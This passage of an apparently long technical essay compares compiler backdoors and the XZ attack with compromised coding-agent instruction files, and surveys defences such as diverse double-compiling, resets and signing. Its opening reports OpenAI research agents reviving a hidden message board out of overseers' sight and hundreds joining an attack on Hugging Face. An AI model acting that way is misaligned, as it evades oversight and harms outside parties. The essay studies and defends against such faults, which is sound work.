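By early July, the agents' activity had made the repository unavailable, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The rebuild deleted the notes as a side effect. The managers in charge of the response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On July 8, agents running an internal research model found a new way to leave notes in the rebuilt repository. OpenAI had trained this model while the earlier notes were in use.

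The revived practice spread quickly. The evaluation organisation METR examined it with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Around 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The practice had begun carelessly, but by then the agents were pursuing goals that were plainly out of bounds.

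Agents also consistently began the messages with "zz", which put them at the top of the list that other agents saw. METR suggests that the first writer may have got the idea from a repository whose name happened to begin that way. Later agents had good reason to copy the prefix, because it was useful and they could see it on every message.

OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which agents had a legitimate tool for working together. It also says training then rewarded improvised communication, which "likely made the idea" of using the repository more obvious to the agents in July. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't establish it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training,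 so its report provides no independent check.

The July agents may instead have reinvented the practice because their situation was similar. Many had a shared place to write and tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so agents can do this without exposure to OpenAI's notes.

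If OpenAI is right, the practice survived the deletion of every note because the model had already learned it in training. That would be much closer to Thompson's backdoor than a bad line in AGENTS.md is, since cleaning the repository would leave the cause in the weights. If the agents instead reinvented the practice, it returned because the conditions that had produced it were still there. Giving the same tasks to a similar model trained without the notes would help show which explanation is right.

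## Detecting and removing a compromise that renews itself

The return of the notes after OpenAI's rebuild bears on the fourth premise, that cleaning what people review does not remove the fault. The premise was true of Thompson's compiler, which could not be cleaned by editing its source. Programmers have since developed reproducible builds, bootstrapping from a small seed, and diverse double-compiling to check or replace a suspect binary. How well each method carries over to coding agents depends largely on the assumptions it makes.

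### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source, built the same way, always gives bit-for-bit identical output. Anyone can then rebuild a published program and compare the result with the binary the project distributes. According to *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring such rebuilds, the aim is to let outsiders confirm that a binary came from its declared source. If an attacker breaks into a project's build machine and adds something to the binary, the outsiders' copies won't match it.

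Most programs need some work before they build this way. Many include the time they were compiled, and archives often store the dates and owners of their files. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of reproducibility in security software, distinguishes bit-by-bit reproducibility from semantic reproducibility, which requires only that two binaries behave the same. Bit-by-bit reproducibility is harder to achieve but far easier to check, because a computer can quickly compare two files, while testing two programs on every possible input is impossible in practice.

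Members of the Debian community started the Reproducible Builds project in 2015 to remove such differences between builds. Progress on compilers was slow. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rebuilt the basic build tools from 17 versions of the NixOS package collection from 2017 to 2023. In 12 of them, one or two packages did not rebuild identically. Until 2021, one of those packages was GCC, the main C compiler on Linux.

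Reproducible builds rely on a clean compiler. If everyone rebuilds a program with the same backdoored compiler, they will all get the same backdoored binary, and their binaries will match.

### Starting from a seed small enough to read

Thompson's backdoor survives only if each new compiler is built with an infected older one. Bootstrapping avoids the older compilers by building a new one from a program small enough for a person to check every byte. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* explains how a Linux distribution with more than 22,000 packages came to be built from a 357-byte seed in 2023.

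The seed, called hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its own source is a list of such pairs with comments. The pair `58`, for instance, is a processor instruction, and hex0 writes it out as a single byte. Anyone can strip the comments, convert the digits with an ordinary tool and get the seed itself. Because the text and the binary are equivalent in this way, GNU Guix counts the binary as source code. The rest follows in stages:

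1. The seed builds hex0 again, then a series of slightly more capable tools, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler.
3. Mes builds a modified version of TinyCC, a small but practical C compiler.
4. TinyCC builds old releases of the standard tools, including GCC 2.95.3, and these lead to GCC 4.9.4.

Bootstrapping from a small seed depends on somebody having read the source at every stage, because a backdoor in the source of Mes would pass into everything built after it. It also depends on the machine running the first steps being uncompromised. In 2023, Guix still needed a 25 MiB binary, about 73,000 times the size of the seed, to direct the early builds, and its developers had not yet dealt with the Linux kernel.

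New releases can also make a compiler harder to bootstrap. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, so a bootstrap has to go through an older release, which may not support newer processors. GCC gained support for RISC-V processors only after it had begun to require C++, so volunteers had to add that support to GCC 4.6.5.

### Diverse double-compiling

Unlike bootstrapping, which replaces the suspect compiler, diverse double-compiling tests it. Wheeler (2009) developed the test in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, building on a short message Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The test needs a second compiler, T, that has an independent origin and can compile the suspect compiler's source code. T can be slow or run on another kind of processor.

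Let S be the source of the suspect compiler and X its binary. As before, c(s, b) is the binary that comes from compiling source s with compiler b. In the common case where a compiler builds its own release, the test goes like this:

1. Compile S with X and check that the result is X again. If it isn't, some part of the build is out of control, and the later comparison would mean little. A backdoored compiler also passes this check.
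2. Compile S with T. The result is stage 1 = c(S, T).
3. Compile S again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2 = c(S, stage 1).
4. Compare stage 2 with X, bit for bit.

One compilation is not enough because two compilers normally translate the same source into different machine code, so stage 1 differs from X even if X is clean. But stage 1 behaves as S specifies, including in how it translates programs into machine code. When stage 1 compiles S into stage 2, it must therefore produce the same bytes as any other faithful build of that compiler would. A clean X is such a build, so it matches stage 2, while a backdoored X differs from stage 2 because it contains code that S doesn't specify.

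With the sizes that Cox measured for Thompson's compiler, the test would give these results:

| | Clean suspect | Backdoored suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect binary X | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| S compiled with X | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| Stage 1 | Depends on T | The same as for the clean suspect |
| Stage 2 | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Stage 2 matches X | Yes | No |

If an older version with different source produced the suspect, the defender uses T to compile that older source and then uses the result to compile S.

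Wheeler used a theorem-proving program to show that, given certain assumptions, a match proves X corresponds to S. T, the machine and the comparison program must contain nothing that interferes with these particular compilations, so T can have a backdoor as long as it does not react to S. T must understand the language as the source requires. The compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input. The attacker has little chance of preparing for T, because the defender can choose it after the attack or write a new one. Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor.

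A match means that people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source, so they still have to read it to check that the compiler is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added data-collecting calls to the programs it compiled, which the test would not normally detect. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but the reason may be a date stored in the file or an ordinary bug. Wheeler's test of TinyCC uncovered a case in which the compiler had compiled itself incorrectly.

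If a backdoor caused the mismatch, stage 2 is a clean replacement. The fourth premise therefore no longer holds for a defender with an independent compiler. Editing S still achieves nothing, but the defender can bring in something from outside the old line of descent, as Ritchie says happened at Bell Labs.

### Which remedy would have caught XZ

Diverse double-compiling would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because the compilers were clean and the harmful code came with the files being built. Bootstrapping would not have caught it either, and in NixOS it made the problem worse. Malka explains that NixOS needs XZ very early in its bootstrap to unpack the source of other programs. Building XZ from its repository requires autoconf, which depends on XZ. NixOS avoided this circular dependency by using the release tarball, which included ready-made build files, one of them malicious.

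An ordinary reproducible build from the tarball would also have failed to reveal the backdoor, since everyone whose system met the backdoor's conditions would have got the same backdoored library. Malka proposes building from both the tarball and GitHub's snapshot of the repository, then comparing the resulting libraries. For a normal release of XZ, the two libraries are identical.

The libraries built from the tarball and from GitHub were also identical for the backdoored release at first, because the script in the tarball did not target NixOS and installed nothing there. When Malka set the variable that the script looked for, the library from the tarball grew to 258 KB, compared with 210 KB for the one from GitHub, and contained an extra function. Debian or Fedora could have found the difference without setting the variable, provided that their builds of XZ were otherwise reproducible.

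Honest tarballs also differ from their repositories, so comparing the two by hand, as Freund did, is tedious as a routine check. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues that people would do better to examine the source in the repository. The PostgreSQL project has made its tarballs reproducible, so anyone can generate one and compare it with the published copy. This comparison would reveal an altered build file even on a system where the backdoor stays inactive. But the method requires the maintainer's cooperation, and Jia Tan, who planted the XZ backdoor, was publishing the project's releases in early 2024.

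### Comparing agents by what they do

A coding agent that gets the same request twice may write two different programs, both correct, so bitwise comparison works for the text files an agent loads but not for the programs it writes. For those, a defender has to settle for semantic reproducibility, which means giving the suspect agent and a clean one the same tasks and running tests on the results.

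This is weaker evidence. Wheeler's comparison concerns a single program and covers every byte of it, whereas a behavioural test covers only the situations that somebody tried. If a fault appears in a share q of tasks, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks all miss it is

```
(1 − q)^n
```

If a fault appears in 1% of tasks, 100 tests will miss it 37% of the time and 300 tests about 5% of the time. A fault triggered by one particular program, as Thompson's was by login, could go undetected through thousands of tests. Even a relevant test can miss the fault if its wording doesn't set off the trigger, as happened when CWEval was run on Roesner and Kohno's agents.

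Tests are more useful against ordinary mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation in the repository left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work after every request, but the agent never saw the results. On average, the final repository passed all the tests in 51% of attempts. Requests that started from a broken repository failed about twice as often as those that started from a clean one, and agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of the test failures they had caused.

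After each failed request, the agent received one outside message saying only that verification had failed, and it was allowed one repair. This raised the average to 59%. After a successful repair, the agent did as well on the next request as if it had never made the mistake. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help. A new session loses the old conversation but inherits the repository, so a restart alone does not remove anything an agent has written to a file. These were accidental errors in code, and an instruction written to make agents copy it might be harder to repair.

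The agents could not supply the message themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs, and the other three rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. The outside check doesn't have to be perfect. When it wrongly rejected one correct piece of work in ten, results fell by at most 2 percentage points, because the agents nearly always left the work intact.

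### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

For an agent, the closest equivalent to Wheeler's compiler T is a model from another company that redoes or reviews the work. Wheeler could rely on T because a self-copying backdoor takes clever programming, so nobody would put the same one into two compilers by accident. But people and models do make the same mistakes by accident. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

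Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents on the original task, which was to write a program that decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. They used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a first set of tests. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

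Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake, which appeared in programs in different languages and from different companies' agents. The specification involved the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

When Ron and colleagues formed every group of three programs and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Some groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs make.

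In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve mostly older models on a wider range of tasks, 224 contest problems. If failures were independent, two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would share F₁ × F₂ / T failures on average, or 1.2 if each fails 6 of 30. In 66% of pairs, the overlap was significantly larger than predicted. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the gain expected from independent failures. The overlap was greatest on unusual inputs, where another program's answer would be most useful as a check.

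Models also make similar errors outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Most of the models in these studies are well behind today's best, but Kim and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect that better models' errors will be more independent.

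A small calculation shows what correlation costs. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share p of faults, and that r is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a fault is

```
p² + r × p × (1 − p)
```

If each reviewer misses a fraction p = 0.2 of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, 12% do. The second reviewer then catches 40% of what the first one missed, instead of 80%.

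*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all of them. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found 43% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. The improvement may not come from independence, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The experiment is also small, and some of its records are incomplete.

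These studies all concern mistakes that models make on their own. A planted instruction is a different problem because both models read it. In Wheeler's test, both compilers read the same source, but the harmful code is outside that source. A second agent that loads the compromised AGENTS.md may follow the same bad rule, since Wang and colleagues' planted text worked to some extent on every model they compared. The second agent should therefore work from the user's request without the project's instruction files. If the two results then differ, that is a reason to suspect the files, though a legitimate project rule could also cause the difference. This comparison would not reveal a bad habit that both models had learned in training.

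### Deleting the files and starting again

Rebuilding from a seed has a simple counterpart for agents. The maintainers delete all the instruction files and saved notes, then write a short new file that a person can check line by line. How harnesses load text suggests an order for doing this:

1. End all running sessions. A session that loaded the old file still has its text in context and could write it back.
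2. Delete the instruction files, saved notes and session summaries, keeping a copy where no agent can read it.
3. Repair the code that agents wrote under the bad rule, since later agents may imitate it.
4. Have a person write the new file, with a reason for each rule. An agent that drafts it from the existing code may infer the bad rule again.
5. Start new sessions and test them on the kinds of task in which the fault appeared.

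A Unix administrator couldn't remove the backdoor by editing the compiler's source, because compiling the clean source S with the compromised binary B\* produces B\* again, or c(S, B\*) = B\*. For an agent with harness h and weights w, replacing the loaded text t with a clean text t′ changes a(t, h, w) to a(t′, h, w). The harness and the weights never contained the old line, so they can't restore it.

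Thompson's victims had to find a clean compiler elsewhere. The user of a compromised instruction file usually already has the equivalent, because the same agent without the file is clean as far as that file is concerned. This is the main reason the fourth premise fails for instruction files.

The reset leaves h and w unchanged. As with the 25 MiB binary that Guix still needed, the user has to trust them without being able to check them fully. If OpenAI is right that its research model learned during training to leave notes, deleting text could not remove the habit. Users can't retrain a large model from scratch, but they can switch to another company's model, much as a programmer can switch compilers. The evidence on shared errors suggests that switching will remove some faults and keep others.

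### What a reset can miss

On GitHub, developers often fork a repository, which creates a copy under their own control. Deleting a harmful rule from the original leaves it in every fork that contains it, and a later contribution from one of those forks can bring it back. Git also keeps earlier versions of each file, so an agent that searches the project's history may find the deleted text.

Caches can also preserve compromised files after the originals are deleted. GitHub and the XZ project both deleted the backdoored tarballs, but Malka could still experiment with one because the NixOS cache had kept a copy. A stored image of an agent's workspace could also keep an old AGENTS.md and restore it whenever somebody started a new agent from the image.

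Private memories are harder to reach. Claude Code, for example, keeps its automatic notes on each user's machine, where the project's maintainers can't see them. Suppose 20 contributors have agents with the bad rule in their notes, and each agent has an independent 5% chance of writing it back into the repository during the next month. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The copies can also take other forms, such as the tools that agents wrote in *EVOMAL*.

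If the maintainers also do not know which line is at fault, they can remove half the file, check whether the fault remains, and repeat with the half that contains it. A 200-line file takes eight rounds. A compiler would need only one run per round, but an agent does not follow a rule every time. If the fault appears in only 30% of runs, the maintainers need nine runs per round for a 96% chance of seeing it at least once, or up to 72 runs in all. The search can also fail if two lines cause the fault only in combination.

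Deleting the whole file avoids the search but also removes the useful rules. Few instructions record a reason, so the maintainers may not know which rules to restore until something breaks.

### Signatures and provenance records

Some developers now sign instruction files to stop unapproved changes from reaching an agent. A signing program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's content, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the keyholder signed. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies this to skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material for agents. The signature covers the whole folder by default, since a harmful change could be in a script as easily as in the main instructions.

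nono, a program for confining agents by the team that created the signing system Sigstore, can sign single instruction files. The code of nono puts a file's hash into a standard statement, signs that statement and stores the result in a bundle for later checking. According to Resilient Cyber's *Your AI agent is running as root*, nono blocks unsigned or altered files before the agent starts. This should stop a worm like the one in *AgentWorm* at the first restart, because the changed AGENTS.md would no longer match its signature. The protection depends on keeping the signing key out of the agent's reach. The harness must also really make the comparison, which the plugin systems affected by Plugin4Shell did not.

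Signing would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, because Jia Tan signed the malicious tarballs and the signatures were genuine. Encryption Consulting, a security company, says in its advice on signing prompts that a signature proves "origin and integrity, not safety." A careless rule about certificates would also get a valid signature if a maintainer approved the file without seeing the problem. The signature shows who signed the file, but not who wrote each line, and the signer may be vouching for text from dozens of people and agents.

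A program can't easily detect malicious instructions by inspecting the text. As Resilient Cyber observes, instruction files are usually written in Markdown, which has no fixed structure to check against, so a malicious instruction has the same form as a legitimate one. NVIDIA calls a skill verified only after cataloguing, scanning, signing and documenting it. Of these steps, scanning is the one that looks for harm, but the detectors that Wang and colleagues tried on rule files were unreliable.

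A provenance record contains more of a file's history than a signature does. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* discusses agent cards, which are files that describe an agent and how other programs can use it. A runtime check can confirm which program is serving a card without revealing that an attacker has replaced it. Red Hat's solution is to link each card cryptographically to the build process that produced it.

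A useful record for an instruction file would include who or what proposed each line, why, and which files the agent had loaded when it wrote the line. Git already records who committed a change and when, but not what an agent had read beforehand. With the fuller record, maintainers who discovered a bad rule could list the sessions that had loaded it and find the code and notes those sessions produced. They would still have to judge each item, as Collin did with Jia Tan's commits.
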